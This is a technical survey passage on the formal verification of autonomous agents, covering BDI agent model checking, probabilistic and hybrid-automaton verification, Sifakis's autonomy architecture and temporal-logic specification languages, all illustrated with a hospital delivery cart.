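AgentSpeak, which Rao introduced in 1996, is a language for programming BDI agents. Each plan has a trigger, a context that must be true for the plan to apply, and a body of steps. Three plans for the cart might be

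+!at(dock) : clear(main) ← drive(main); turn left; stop
+!at(dock) : clear(side) ← drive(side); turn right; stop
+person ahead : true ← halt.

Here "+!" marks a new goal and "+" a new belief. Izzo, Qu and Veres (2018), in *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning*, describe how Jason, a widely used version of AgentSpeak, runs such a program. One cycle goes as follows:

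1. The agent updates its beliefs from its sensors and messages, and records the changes as events. Suppose a porter's message adds the goal of being at the dock.
2. The agent selects one event and finds the applicable plans, meaning those with a matching trigger and a true context. If both corridors are clear, the first two plans apply.
3. It adopts one of them, say the plan for the main corridor, as an intention.
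4. It selects one of its intentions and carries out the next step, so the cart starts driving.

If the side corridor later empties, the agent gains a belief, but that belief triggers no plan, so the cart doesn't compare the corridors again. This is how the program limits deliberation. The programmer also has to give the agent a way to drop a goal, for instance by writing a plan that removes the goal when a cancellation arrives.

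When a person steps in front of the cart, the agent adopts the third plan as a second intention. Jason advances only one intention in each cycle, so the delivery plan may take another step before the cart halts. An engineer would therefore leave emergency stops to the feedback layer underneath.

### Checking the program that the agent runs

In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018) narrowed the gap between theory and implementation by checking the agent's actual program. They wrote their agents in Gwendolen, a BDI language similar to AgentSpeak, and checked them with Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF). This model checker runs the program on a Java virtual machine that can return to earlier choices and try the alternatives until it has covered every possible execution. Checking the program directly avoids the need for a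 separate model of the agent, which might not match the program.

Verifying the agent requires a model of its inputs. Dennis and colleagues use the program to identify which perceptions and messages could reach the agent. Whenever the agent acts, a stand-in for the environment delivers a random selection of these inputs, and AJPF explores every possible selection. The verification therefore covers even absurd combinations, such as a car driver braking and accelerating at once.

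The properties to check are written in temporal logic with added operators for the agent's beliefs, goals, intentions and actions. The symbol □ means "at every moment from now on", ◇ means "at some moment", and B means "the agent believes". Dennis and colleagues prove □B¬bad (the agent always believes that nothing bad is happening) instead of the safety property □¬bad, and ◇B good instead of the liveness property ◇good. The agent should never deliberately choose something it believes is unsafe, and should always try to achieve its goals as far as its beliefs and abilities allow.

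They write that any such guarantee is "about the autonomous system's decisions, not about its external effects". For example, AJPF might prove that the cart drives on only when it believes the path is clear. If the cart's sonar misses a smooth wall, the cart will believe the path is clear and hit the wall without violating the property.

Dennis and colleagues prefer to prove what they can about the agent and then add each assumption about the world as an explicit premise. They do this because a model of the whole world also rests on assumptions, which its users and builders may not notice.

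Their simplest example is a robot searching a grid of nine squares for a person buried in rubble. AJPF proved that if the robot never believes it sees the person, it eventually believes it has visited every square. To conclude that the robot really finds the person, Dennis and colleagues added three premises: the robot believes it sees the person exactly when they share a square, its beliefs about its own position are always correct, and the person doesn't move. A theorem prover then derived the result. Without the third premise the proof fails, because the person could keep moving into squares the robot has just left.

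The satellite example is a better test, because engineers had written the program without verification in mind and had already tried it in simulation and on laboratory hardware. Each satellite had to take its place in a formation and switch fuel lines if a thruster failed. These are some of the results, from a dual-core laptop:

| Situation | Property proved | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One satellite, no failures | If planning and plan execution succeed, it eventually believes it is holding its position | 33 | 10 s |
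| One satellite, any of three thrusters may break | If planning succeeds, it eventually believes that it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
| One satellite, only one thruster may break | If planning, plan execution and repairs succeed, it eventually believes it is holding its position | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| Leader of four satellites | If all four respond, it eventually believes they have formed a line | 1,381 | 18 min 6 s |
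| Leader, changing formation | If all four respond, whenever it believes they form a square, it eventually believes they form a line | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |

Model checking exposed cases that the earlier tests had missed, such as a thruster breaking again after a successful repair, or a new fault being reported after the satellite has abandoned its manoeuvre. The engineers added plans to handle these cases. But the method is slow. When Dennis and colleagues tried to prove the repair property with all three thrusters liable to break, the check became too large to build in reasonable time. These programs are also small and have few inputs, and each new input multiplies the number of combinations to check.

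In the third example, an agent drives a car with adaptive cruise control. Other researchers had already proved, with a theorem prover called KeYmaera, that cars following a certain distance rule never collide. Dennis and colleagues gave their agent extra goals, such as driving at the speed limit and returning to the left-hand lane, and proved that it still accelerates or changes lane only when it believes this is safe. They assume that the software computes "safe" correctly. The agent's proof would still succeed if a programmer forgot to include the distance covered during the reaction time, such as 30 metres for one second at 30 metres per second.

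### Agents with probabilities

Sensors and actions can fail, and assigning probabilities to these failures can be more realistic than ignoring them. Izzo and colleagues designed the Limited Instruction Set Agent (LISA) to make this practical. In each cycle, a Jason agent chooses which event to handle, which plan to adopt and which intention to advance. LISA handles all events and advances all current plans at once, so only the choice of plan remains. This greatly reduces the number of states.

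The state of a LISA agent consists of its beliefs, its current events and the step it has reached in each plan. The programmer supplies probabilities for what the sensors report and for whether actions succeed, and a script translates the program into a model for PRISM, a probabilistic model checker. If an event never makes more than one plan applicable, the model is a Markov chain, in which each state has fixed probabilities for what comes next. Otherwise it is a Markov decision process, in which the agent may first have a choice between plans. Izzo and colleagues' theorem for Markov chains requires only that all plans have different triggering conditions. This requirement is slightly too weak, because different conditions can be true at the same time, as when both of the cart's corridors are clear.

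Their case study is an unmanned boat that searches an area for mines. It has ten plans and four kinds of perception, and may have to wait for instructions in rough seas or go back over places it has missed. They wrote one version for each type of model:

- The Markov chain had 157,072 states and gave a probability of 0.6389 that the boat completes its mission within 100 steps.
- The decision process had 270,268 states and gave a probability of at least 0.6357, however the boat chooses between applicable plans.

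PRISM took about 38 seconds to build each model and about two seconds to answer the question. The boat could therefore store the model on board and consult it before choosing a plan.

Without probabilities, a model checker could show only that the mission might not finish in time. But PRISM checks a translation of the program rather than the program that runs, so its results depend on the translation being right. They also depend on the probabilities being right, and one line of the boat's program simply sets the probability of a rough sea at 0.5.

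### Goal networks as hybrid automata

Neither method models continuous changes in position or battery charge. Braman (2009) included such changes in *Safety Verification and Failure Analysis of Goal-Based Hybrid Control Systems*. She worked at Caltech on control programs modelled on the Mission Data System, an architecture from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In these programs, a goal is a constraint on some quantity over a period of time, such as a speed limit on part of a rover's route. A goal may have several *tactics*, or alternative sets of subgoals. The rover's choice of tactic depends on conditions it can observe but not directly control, such as the health of its sensors. Goals and their subgoals form a tree, and the goal at the top is called a *root goal*.

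Braman's software converts a network of goals into a *hybrid automaton*, a state machine in which each state, called a location, has its own equations for how continuous quantities change. Each location represents a set of goals that the system can pursue together, with one branch from each root goal active at that stage. She proved that every run of the network corresponds to a path through the automaton and vice versa, so if the automaton can't reach an unsafe state, neither can the network.

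The number of locations grows roughly exponentially with the number of root goals. With n root goals active at once and k branches for each, there are k^n combinations, minus any whose goals conflict. For the cart, two routes, three speed limits and three ways of managing the battery give up to 18 locations. Adding another goal with three branches raises the maximum to 54.

A rover with eight root goals, spread over several stages, needed only 38 locations. But the models of its sensors and surroundings increased the total to more than 200,000 discrete states, too many for an existing model checker, PHAVer, to handle exactly. After Braman simplified the models to 3,726 states, PHAVer found unsafe states the rover could reach, and she corrected the network.

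Her larger example was a balloon-like probe for Titan, a moon of Saturn. It had 544 locations and over 2.5 million discrete states, and PHAVer could not verify it. Braman then required every possible combination of observed conditions to match some set of tactics. With this restriction, the conditions attached to the locations determine the transitions between them, so her own program, InVeriant, doesn't have to list the transitions. Converting the network took about 15 minutes, and checking it took two. The check showed that the probe's power could drop below the permitted minimum of 10 per cent in strong wind and weak sunlight, so Braman added a tactic to prevent this. However, InVeriant still lists all the locations, and their number still grows exponentially.

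### What the proof assumes of learned parts

*Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) recommends giving a system's executive decisions to a symbolic component such as a BDI agent so that engineers can verify them. In one case, researchers encoded the UK Civil Aviation Authority's Rules of the Air and verified that an agent always obeyed them. The paper treats controlling machine learning as a separate task. This suggests a convenient division in which neural networks recognise obstacles and steer, while the proof covers only the agent.

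The division nearly works for properties of decisions. AJPF tries every combination of the listed perceptions, so the proof already covers the input a network produces when it mistakes a person for a shadow. However, the network must output one of those perceptions, must not be able to act without the agent, and must not change its output at moments the proof leaves out. To limit the search, Dennis and colleagues treated reasoning as instantaneous and let the satellite's perceptions change only when the agent acted. A camera network that revises its output thirty times a second may violate this assumption.

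Proving properties of the world requires assumptions about the learned parts. To prove that the cart never touches anyone, we must assume that whenever it believes the path is clear, the path is in fact clear for long enough to let it stop, and that its controller stops it when told to. To prove that the cart arrives, we must also assume that when the path is clear for long enough, the cart comes to believe it is clear. A network that reported a person in every image would never cause a collision, but the cart would never reach the dock.

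Most of the difficulty can lie in the premises of the agent's proof. The satellite agent requests a manoeuvre from a planning component and receives only the manoeuvre's name, which it passes to the flight controller. Engineers could replace the planning component and the flight controller with neural networks without changing the agent's proof, but they would then have to show that the networks satisfy the premise that executing a manoeuvre eventually brings the satellite into position.

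It is hard to show that a trained network meets such a premise without exception. Dennis and colleagues therefore hope for theorems that assume, for example, that sensor data are correct 98 per cent of the time. But a detector that is right in 98 per cent of independent observations has only about a 13 per cent chance of being right 100 times in a row. Successive camera images also aren't independent, since a coat that causes an error in one image will probably cause another in the next.

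Braman calculated how estimation errors would affect her verified Titan probe. Its estimators, though not neural networks, had the same job of telling the control program what condition the world was in. She assumed that they were right 80 to 99 per cent of the time, depending on the quantity being estimated. The probability of flying too low with poor visibility and an uncertain position was then about 0.009 at each step, which she considered fairly low. By her formula, the probability of at least one such failure in 100 steps is about 60 per cent. A real spacecraft, NASA's DART, crashed into the satellite it was meant to approach because an error in its estimated position kept its collision-avoidance software from working.

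The agent itself can also learn. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) surveys such agents, including some that use Q-learning, a method of learning from rewards which actions to take. If learning affects only the choice between applicable plans, LISA's decision process already covers it, because the minimum probability computed from that process holds however the agent chooses. An agent that learns new plans is harder to verify, because the proof covered only the old ones. Dennis and colleagues propose that such an agent check for itself whether a new plan would violate its safety constraints.

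Newer designs keep the symbolic agent because it can be verified. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) uses a BDI agent partly because AJPF can check its program before operation, without slowing the robot down. It proposes checking, for example, that the agent will eventually believe it has reached its goal location. Whether that belief is correct depends on the component that estimates the robot's position.

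## What general foundation have Harel, Marron and Sifakis proposed?

A proof about a BDI agent covers the agent's choices but relies on assumptions about perception, path planning and the other machines in the building. Joseph Sifakis, a computer scientist at the Verimag laboratory in Grenoble and one of the inventors of model checking, has tried since 2018 to fit all of these into one general model. David Harel, who coined the term "reactive systems" with Pnueli, and Assaf Marron, his colleague at the Weizmann Institute, later joined Sifakis in calling for a common foundation for the field. Their proposal is only partly mathematical and has changed considerably between papers.

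### Five functions

Sifakis (2018), in *Autonomous Systems*, defines autonomy as an agent's capacity to achieve a set of coordinated goals by its own means, without human intervention, while adapting to changes in its environment. He divides this capacity into five functions:

- Perception turns raw sensor readings into relevant information, such as "there is a person four metres ahead".
- Reflection uses that information to build and update a model of the environment.
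- Goal management chooses which goals to pursue in the present situation.
- Planning works out how to achieve them.
- Self-adaptation adjusts goal management and planning through learning and reasoning, for instance when the hospital cart learns that the main corridor fills up at visiting time.

He arrives at these functions by comparing five machines:

| System | What it senses | How it decides |
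|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | The room temperature and the state of the heater | A fixed controller switches the heater on at one temperature and off at another |
| Automatic train shuttle | Numbers for position, speed and the state of equipment | A fixed controller keeps it safe, while commands computed during the run adapt it to the load and improve comfort |
| Chess robot | Still images of the board | It chooses among strategies during the game and uses stored patterns to save time |
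| Soccer robot | Moving images of the players and the ball | It plans during the game, under strict time limits |
| Driverless car | Data from several kinds of sensor, which it has to combine | It plans among a changing number of road users, under traffic rules that are hard to formalise |

Sifakis doesn't count the thermostat as autonomous. It needs none of the five functions. Its goals never change, its designer wrote out the whole controller in advance, and it can observe and control everything in its small environment. It also receives the temperature as a number that needs no interpretation.

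The point about the controller is hard to reconcile with another of his claims, that autonomy depends on what a system does and not on the technique behind it. A robot with a universal plan, Schoppers's store of responses worked out in advance, could behave exactly like a robot that plans as it goes, but under the thermostat test, only the second would be autonomous in its decisions. In practice the test still separates simple systems from complex ones, because nobody can write out a full controller for a busy street.

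The requirement for autonomy has also become stricter. In the 2018 paper, an agent needed at least one of the five functions, so a camera that recognises faces would qualify. Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2020), in *Autonomics*, require all five, with little or no intervention from people or other systems. This is closer to the usual meaning of the word, though it excludes a chess robot that never adjusts its own methods. Both papers also allow for degrees of autonomy, depending on how the machine and its human operators divide the work. For example, a porter who picks the cart's next job is doing part of its goal management.

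### Agents on a map

The most mathematical part of the 2018 paper describes how several agents share an environment. The components are agents, which can compute, and objects, such as a ball or an obstacle, which can't. Each component has a place on a map, which is a graph, and a function written @ gives the node where it is. A *configuration* consists of the states and places of all the components. Rules specify operations that change the configuration when a condition holds. Sifakis calls a map with its components and rules a *motif*. A car can belong to one motif for its stretch of road and to another for the platoon it is driving in.

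This is a transition system, meaning a set of states with a relation that specifies which state can follow which. Its runs are therefore traces, and it can have safety and liveness properties. To see what one can prove in it, divide a one-way corridor into numbered cells and use a rule that Sifakis gives as an illustration:

for all a: mobile, if @(a) = n and cell n + 1 is empty, then @(a) := n + 1.

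A cart may move forward one cell if that cell is empty. Suppose no two carts share a cell at the start. A cart can enter cell n + 1 only from cell n, which holds at most one cart, and only when cell n + 1 is empty. So no two carts share a cell after the step, and by the same argument they never will. The proof works for any number of carts and any length of corridor. Sifakis's model is exact enough to support this result, though he doesn't state it or any other theorem.

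The proof assumes that the rule uses each cart's true position, but a real cart has only its sensors' estimate. Sifakis acknowledges this and proposes first proving that the system works when sensors and perception are flawless, then dealing with failures separately. The proof also assumes that everything moving in the corridor obeys the rule, but a person can step into a cell that a cart already occupies.

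The rule also doesn't guarantee progress. If the corridor forms a ring with a cart in every cell, no cart can ever move. Sifakis and Harel (2023), in *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, give an example in which four vehicles at a four-way stop all follow the right-of-way rule and wait for one another forever.

Harel, Marron and Sifakis also conclude that formal verification of an autonomous system's global properties is not feasible, because it becomes undecidable once the number of components can vary, even if each component has finitely many states. This conclusion is too strong. Undecidability means that no single algorithm can settle the question for every such system, but people can still prove properties of particular systems, as the corridor shows. They have to find the invariant themselves, which is far harder for a city's traffic than for a row of cells.

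In 2018, Sifakis wanted a theory for inferring a whole system's properties from those of its agents and objects, or for combining proven architectures in a way that preserves their properties. He described both as largely open problems. In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2026) still warns that individually safe agents can be dangerous together. He mentions a fleet of driverless cars that blocked an intersection for hours, and blames each car's optimisation of its own driving. But the news coverage he cites concerns a power cut in San Francisco, so the optimisation was probably not the only cause.

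The 2026 paper describes three ways such a community changes. Agents appear and disappear, move and so acquire new neighbours, and join or leave organisations such as platoons. The 2018 rules can already express all three by creating and deleting components, changing their places and moving them between motifs. The newer question is why agents should cooperate at all. A cart scored only on its own deliveries has no reason to spend time telling the others that a lift is broken. Sifakis thinks that norms, incentives and sanctions are needed to align each agent's interests with the common goal, and that better communication protocols can't replace them. He doesn't say which incentives would work, and this part of the proposal has no formal model.

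### Three challenges

Harel and colleagues call the engineering foundation they want *autonomics*. It would be public and controlled by its community, and would include methods, tools and ways of choosing between designs. Their paper, *Autonomics*, is a call for research and contains no experiments or theorems. It concentrates on three challenges in building systems that make decisions, and its main example is a vehicle that makes deliveries around a factory, much like the hospital cart.

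The challenge of specification is to state what the vehicle should do in situations that nobody has foreseen. Suppose the vehicle sees an object in its path that it can't recognise. It can't apply a rule about pallets or puddles until it knows whether the object is one. Harel and colleagues suggest that the vehicle send a picture to a server, which either identifies the object, so that the vehicle can apply its existing rules, or tells it what to do. To support this, they propose building libraries of concepts that record what each kind of thing does and what one can do with it. The vehicle would still need a safe rule to follow until the answer arrives, and for objects the server doesn't recognise either.

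Goals can also conflict. The owner of a chemical plant may want the vehicle to drive carefully past a stop sign without stopping when a delivery is very urgent, but the manufacturer, to limit its own liability, has programmed the vehicle to obey every sign. Harel and colleagues doubt that the people involved can settle all such cases beforehand. This matters for verification because a proof needs a specification, and the parties haven't agreed on one.

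The second challenge is analysis, which covers the simulation, testing and formal verification of systems that operate among many people and other machines. For example, a tester might want to know whether a vehicle will go between or around two posts that are barely further apart than its own width. If it goes between them, it may have judged the gap correctly or failed to recognise one of the posts, so the test has to record what the vehicle perceived as well as where it went. Harel and colleagues also want a measure of how many of the relevant situations a set of tests has covered. The distance driven, which manufacturers often report, is a poor measure of this because even a million kilometres on an empty motorway would include few of the situations that arise in a crowded yard.

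The third challenge is to combine *model-based* design, in which engineers write the rules and algorithms, with *data-driven* design, in which a system learns its behaviour from examples. In a self-driving car, for example, a trained network can read traffic signs while a written rule keeps the car below the speed limit. Written rules may be enough for staying in lane on a clean, well-marked road, but a sand-covered road may need a learned controller. The car then needs a component that decides whether the road is sandy, and engineers have to choose how to build that too. If that component makes an error, it could activate the wrong controller, even if both controllers work perfectly in their own conditions.

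Harel and colleagues list several ways to combine the two approaches. One approach can process the data before the other takes over, each can handle separate subproblems, or both can solve the whole problem, with the answer chosen by vote. Written rules can also wrap a learned component and keep its decisions within limits.

### Hybrid design and relative proofs

By 2023 Sifakis and Harel had settled on using neural networks mainly for perception and, preferably, model-based methods for decisions. They combine the two because they think engineers can't foresee enough to model everything or justify enough trust in a network that does everything.

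Sifakis and Harel divide decisions into three levels. Short-term goals, such as keeping a safe distance, have strict deadlines but suit established control theory. Medium-term goals include overtaking and crossing intersections. Long-term goals, such as completing a trip, allow more time. They consider the medium-term goals the hardest, because these combine safety requirements with an unpredictable environment. The division resembles Gat's three layers and 4D/RCS, an earlier and more detailed architecture from the US standards institute NIST. Sifakis and Harel admit it isn't clear whether anyone has fully applied 4D/RCS beyond modest demonstrations.

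An engineer can verify each level separately, for example by proving that the collision-avoidance system works under certain conditions. The levels must also be compatible, since an overtaking manoeuvre may require acceleration just when the lower level has to brake. For the learned parts, Sifakis and Harel propose *relative verification*, which means proving that the rest of the system is correct on the assumption that the learned parts are. Dennis and colleagues did much the same when they added premises about perception to their agent proofs. Defining correctness for a learned part is difficult. Sifakis and Harel expect the definition to be a statement about probabilities, but don't supply one.

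They introduce relative verification because they hold that nobody can verify learned components mathematically, and in 2026 Sifakis repeats that testing is the only way to validate a neural network. The cart's controller at its stopping line is a small counterexample. If the distance x is at least 0, so is the next distance, x − 0.5x = 0.5x, and the cart therefore never crosses the line from any permitted start. Sifakis and Harel themselves call results on verifying ReLU networks promising. Their pessimism is more justified for perception, because a proof needs a precise specification and nobody has an exact formula for which images contain a person.

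They also want engineers to rely less on proving everything at design time. Traditionally, engineers list the hazards and build a way to detect, isolate and recover from each one. Sifakis and Harel cite an analysis that lists 176 types of hazard for autonomous vehicles, in nine categories, and an open environment will produce others. They therefore favour *runtime assurance*, in which a trusted monitor replaces the output of an untrusted controller with that of a trusted one when it detects a violation of essential properties. Design-time proof is still needed, but for a smaller part of the system. Engineers have to show that the monitor reacts early enough and that the trusted controller can take over safely.

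Harel, Marron and Sifakis see simulation and testing as the only realistic method for checking the system as a whole. The simulator must not only look lifelike but also make the configurations available, so that a program can check statements such as "the vehicle waits in front of the stop sign" on each simulated run.

### A decision through the 2026 architecture

The 2026 paper rearranges the five functions around a knowledge base, which serves as the agent's long-term memory. It holds the agent's goals, what the agent is able and authorised to do, and the states of the agent and the outside world. It also holds *norms*, rules about which actions the agent may, must or must not take, and *value systems*, which weigh costs, benefits and risks. Three modules read and update this memory. The perception module interprets the world, the reactive module responds to it, and the proactive module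 manages the agent's own condition.

Goals come in two kinds. An *invariant goal*, such as never touching anyone, is a safety property. A *transient goal*, such as delivering linen to the dock, ends when the agent achieves or abandons it.

Suppose the cart is carrying linen when its battery falls to 14 per cent. One of its *operating conditions*, the internal conditions it needs to do its job, is a charge of at least 15 per cent. The proactive module detects the failure and generates what Sifakis calls a meta-goal, a set of goals that could each restore the condition: charge at station A, charge at station B, or have a porter change the battery. It then removes the options that aren't feasible or permitted. No porter is on duty, and the way to station A leads through a ward that carts may not enter at mealtimes. Only station B remains, so it passes "charge at station B" to the reactive module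 as a transient goal. If several options had remained, the value system would have chosen among them.

Meanwhile, the perception module finds a person in the camera image, checks that the position is plausible, and records it. The reactive module builds a tree of possible futures in which the cart's actions alternate with those of the environment. If the cart drives on, the person may step aside or stay, and if it waits, the person may leave. The module rejects driving on because one branch ends in a collision. It selects a plan that begins with waiting and carries out only that first action. Once the person has left, it builds a new tree and the cart moves.

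The cart must also decide whether to deliver the linen or charge first. If the delivery uses 4 per cent of the charge and the drive from the dock to station B another 3, the cart can do both and arrive with 7 per cent left, so its value system may reasonably put the delivery first. But suppose the cart also uses 0.1 per cent for every minute it waits. If people block its way for more than 70 minutes in total, it runs out of power before it reaches the station. The architecture does not rule this out. A proof that the cart reaches the station would need an assumption about how long people block its way, as the proof for the teleo-reactive program did.

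This example also shows that the architecture's categories are less exact than safety and liveness. The battery condition can fail and be restored, so the corresponding requirement is a liveness property, that the cart eventually recharges whenever its charge is low. Transient goals are harder to classify, because a cart that may abandon a delivery at any time can meet the requirement "deliver or abandon" by immediately abandoning every delivery. Cohen and Levesque dealt with this by stating when an agent may drop a goal, but Sifakis gives no such rule.

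He also leaves the role of norms unclear. In some passages norms limit the planner to permitted actions, while in others the agent may weigh the gain from breaking a norm against the likely sanction. If a norm bars the cart from the ward at mealtimes, only the second reading would let it enter when the linen is urgent enough. Engineers would have to choose one reading before they could prove anything about the cart's conduct.

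Sifakis describes the architecture as a theoretical model that identifies the components an agent needs without prescribing how to build them. He states no theorem about it. The tree of futures is defined exactly, but the modules that build the tree, retrieve knowledge and choose goals are described only informally.

### Planning and the rival approaches

Sifakis calls planning the Achilles' heel of AI agents, partly because the tree of possible actions and responses is so large. If the cart can take three actions at each step and the environment can respond in four ways, the tree has 12 outcomes after one step, about 249,000 after five and about 62 billion after ten. An agent can look only a limited number of steps ahead. That may be enough for simple safety goals, but a cart that needs three steps to stop has to look at least three steps ahead.

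He wants a planner that preserves the invariant goals whatever the environment does and keeps the transient goals achievable. Keeping a goal achievable does not guarantee that it will be achieved. A cart that waits in the corridor all day can keep the dock within reach at every moment and never get there. A liveness guarantee requires a plan that makes the cart arrive, under a suitable assumption about the environment. Treating planning as a game between agent and environment makes this difference precise.

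Sifakis argues that current learning methods don't provide such planners. He says that language models prompted to reason in steps, or to search a tree of such steps, still produce a fixed sequence of actions. This is true of the methods he cites, which date from 2022 and 2023, but not of agents that read the result of each action before choosing the next. Even those agents aren't guaranteed to meet an invariant goal. He also points out that standard reinforcement learning maximises average reward and so doesn't ensure that the agent respects a constraint at every moment. He is right about the training, but it may still be possible to prove that the trained controller respects the constraint.

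His own architecture depends on finding the right knowledge at the right time, and he considers neither of the two methods he compares satisfactory for autonomous agents. Searching by numerical similarity is fast but imprecise. Following links in a graph of facts is precise but slow, and the agent must already know what to ask for. Part of his evidence is that language models that translate questions into database queries are usually right less than 90 per cent of the time. Even at 90 per cent, if errors are independent, the chance that ten queries in a row succeed is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. A cart that fails to retrieve the mealtime norm will drive through the ward even though the norm is in its memory.

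The closest rival is the BDI model. Sifakis claims four advantages over it: his agents compute plans while running instead of taking them from a library, perception is an explicit part of the model, a proactive module monitors the agent itself, and norms are central. The self-monitoring claim is weak, because a BDI programmer can write a plan with the trigger "+battery(low)" that adds the goal of reaching a charger. Computing new plans is a real advantage in unfamiliar situations, but it makes verification harder, because someone would have to prove that the planner produces acceptable plans from every model of the world the agent may build. Learning new plans also makes a BDI agent harder to verify.

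Sifakis dismisses the idea that reasoning will emerge from ever larger neural networks as a technically unfounded gamble, citing only a personal communication. The dispute over scaling matters less to his case than he suggests, because even a network that reasons very well comes without a proof that it keeps its invariant goals. He is more sympathetic to neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with symbolic reasoning, but thinks it often neglects the rest of the agent. A third approach, associated with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, trains a *world model* to predict how surroundings will change. Sifakis uses prediction too, but objects that predicting what will happen doesn't settle what the agent should do. He also doubts that such models can capture the dynamic properties of objects from images alone. These papers include no experiments comparing the architecture with its rivals,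 so the case for it rests on argument.

### Behaviour and cognition

Sifakis also thinks that proofs about behaviour, even if engineers could supply them, would not show that an agent is trustworthy. *Behavioural properties* concern what a system does, which an observer can see from its inputs and outputs. *Cognitive properties* depend on how it decides, and therefore on its knowledge, norms and values. For example, if an agent says that the Earth is flat, an observer can't tell whether it is lying or mistaken without knowing what it knows.

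A driving examiner sees a candidate handle a few situations and assumes that the candidate understands traffic well enough to handle many others. Sifakis doubts that this assumption holds for machines. He cites simulations of four open autopilots, published by him and three colleagues in 2024, in which success in a difficult scenario did not guarantee success in an easier one with fewer vehicles or larger distances. This result raises a difficulty for his 2023 suggestion with Harel to group similar scenarios and test one from each group, which saves effort only if the system behaves similarly in similar scenarios.

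He expresses some cognitive properties in logic. An agent x is dishonest if

says(x, p) ∧ knows(x, ¬p),

that is, if it asserts p while knowing that p is false. It acts irresponsibly if it does something it knows its norms N prohibit:

does(x, a) ∧ knows(x, ¬right(x, do(x, a), N)).

Sifakis doesn't hold an agent responsible for violating a prohibition it doesn't know about. Suppose two carts drive through the ward at mealtime along the same path, but only one has the norm against this in its knowledge base. Under this definition, only that cart acts irresponsibly, so a manufacturer could prevent irresponsible conduct by deleting the norm. The definition therefore also needs a requirement about what the agent ought to know.

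For an agent with a readable knowledge base, these properties are less novel than Sifakis suggests. If each state in a trace includes the contents of that knowledge base, "the agent never does what it knows to be prohibited" is a safety property in Alpern and Schneider's sense. Dennis and colleagues already check properties that relate a program's beliefs to its actions. Their word "believes" is better than Sifakis's "knows", because an entry in a knowledge base can be false. A neural network may have no such entries to read. Even where a knowledge base exists, a verifier must show that the agent's decisions depend on it.

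Sifakis doesn't think satisfying these formulas would make a machine responsible. He thinks responsibility also requires acting with intent and bearing the consequences, and a machine can't suffer from punishment. He treats a machine's failure to follow the norms its developers built into it as a breach of safety. On this view, a cart that enters the ward against its norms has failed in the same sense as one that crosses its stopping line.

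## In what languages are goals and reactions specified?

To prove that the cart never enters the ward at mealtimes, an engineer first has to write that rule in a language with an exact meaning. English is too ambiguous. For example, "The cart waits until the path is clear" may or may not imply that the path will eventually clear, and the two readings need different proofs. Logicians and control theorists have designed several exact languages, which differ mainly in what they can express about time and quantity.

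### Linear temporal logic

*Linear temporal logic* (LTL), which Pnueli proposed for programs in 1977, describes traces using statements such as "clear" or "dock" that are either true or false at each step. Besides "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→), it has four operators that refer to later steps:

- □p, "always p", holds at a step if p holds then and at every later step.
- ◇p, "eventually p", holds if p holds then or at some later step.
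- ○p, "next p", holds if p holds one step later.
- p U q, "p until q", holds if q holds then or at some later step, and p holds at every step before that.

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at the trace's first step. Many papers write □, ◇ and ○ as G, F and X.

"Never collide" is □¬collision. "Reach the dock again and again" is □◇dock: at every step, the cart is at the dock or will be there later, so there is no last time. The order of the operators matters, because ◇□dock means that from some step on the cart stays at the dock forever. The cart's whole requirement, with its condition about the path, is

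□¬collision ∧ (□◇clear → □◇dock).

A cart that stays parked at the dock forever also satisfies □◇dock. If the cart is supposed to make rounds, the engineer should add □◇store, which requires it to keep returning to the linen store.

LTL specifies the order of steps but not how long they last. The formula □◇clear is true if the path keeps becoming clear, even for only one step at a time, whether a step lasts a millisecond or an hour. An engineer can require the path to be clear for three consecutive steps, again and again, by writing □◇(clear ∧ ○clear ∧ ○○clear), but this approach becomes unwieldy for a thousand steps.

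### Separating assumptions from guarantees

Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, include in a specification both the requirements on a system and the assumptions about what it can't control. General LTL does not mark which is which. *GR(1)*, or generalised reactivity of rank 1, does so by restricting formulas to a fixed form. Nir Piterman, Pnueli and Yaniv Sa'ar introduced it in 2006. Its specifications look like this:

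(startₑ ∧ □stepₑ ∧ □◇a₁ ∧ … ∧ □◇aₘ) → (startₛ ∧ □stepₛ ∧ □◇g₁ ∧ … ∧ □◇gₙ).

The left side contains the environment assumptions and the right side the system's guarantees. The step conditions may refer only to the present step and the next one. For the cart, the parts might be:

| | Assumed of the environment | Guaranteed by the cart |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | The corridor is empty | The cart is at its charging point |
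| At every step | A person moves at most one cell and never walks into the cart | The cart moves at most one cell and never enters a cell that a person is in or entering |
| Again and again | The path is clear | The cart is at the dock |

Engineers must rewrite some requirements to fit the GR(1) form. One example is "Whenever someone asks the cart to move aside, it eventually does", which is □(asked → ◇aside) in LTL. The engineer can add a variable, *pending*, that turns on with the request and off when the cart moves aside, and then require □◇¬pending. Engineers accept this extra work because constructing a controller from a GR(1) specification takes much less computation than constructing one from LTL in general.

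The weakness of this form is that an "if … then" statement is true whenever its first part is false. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026) gives the usual example of "every request is eventually granted", which is true of any trace without requests. Logicians call this *vacuous* satisfaction, and in a controller it can be dangerous. Suppose a person is in a dead-end corridor and the cart stops across the only exit. The path never clears, so the assumption □◇clear fails and the cart meets its specification without ever reaching the dock. A controller computed from the formula could do this, because nothing in the formula forbids it.

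Safety guarantees to the right of the arrow can also stop applying. If one visitor walks into the cart, the assumption fails and the formula no longer forbids the cart to hit somebody else. The cart's LTL formula avoids this by keeping □¬collision outside the "if … then". "Collision" must then mean that the cart moves into a person, since no controller can stop a person from walking into the cart. The engineer should also check that the closed loop has at least one trace in which the assumptions hold. Otherwise the implication is vacuously true, and proving it does not establish the guarantees.

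### Tasks that end

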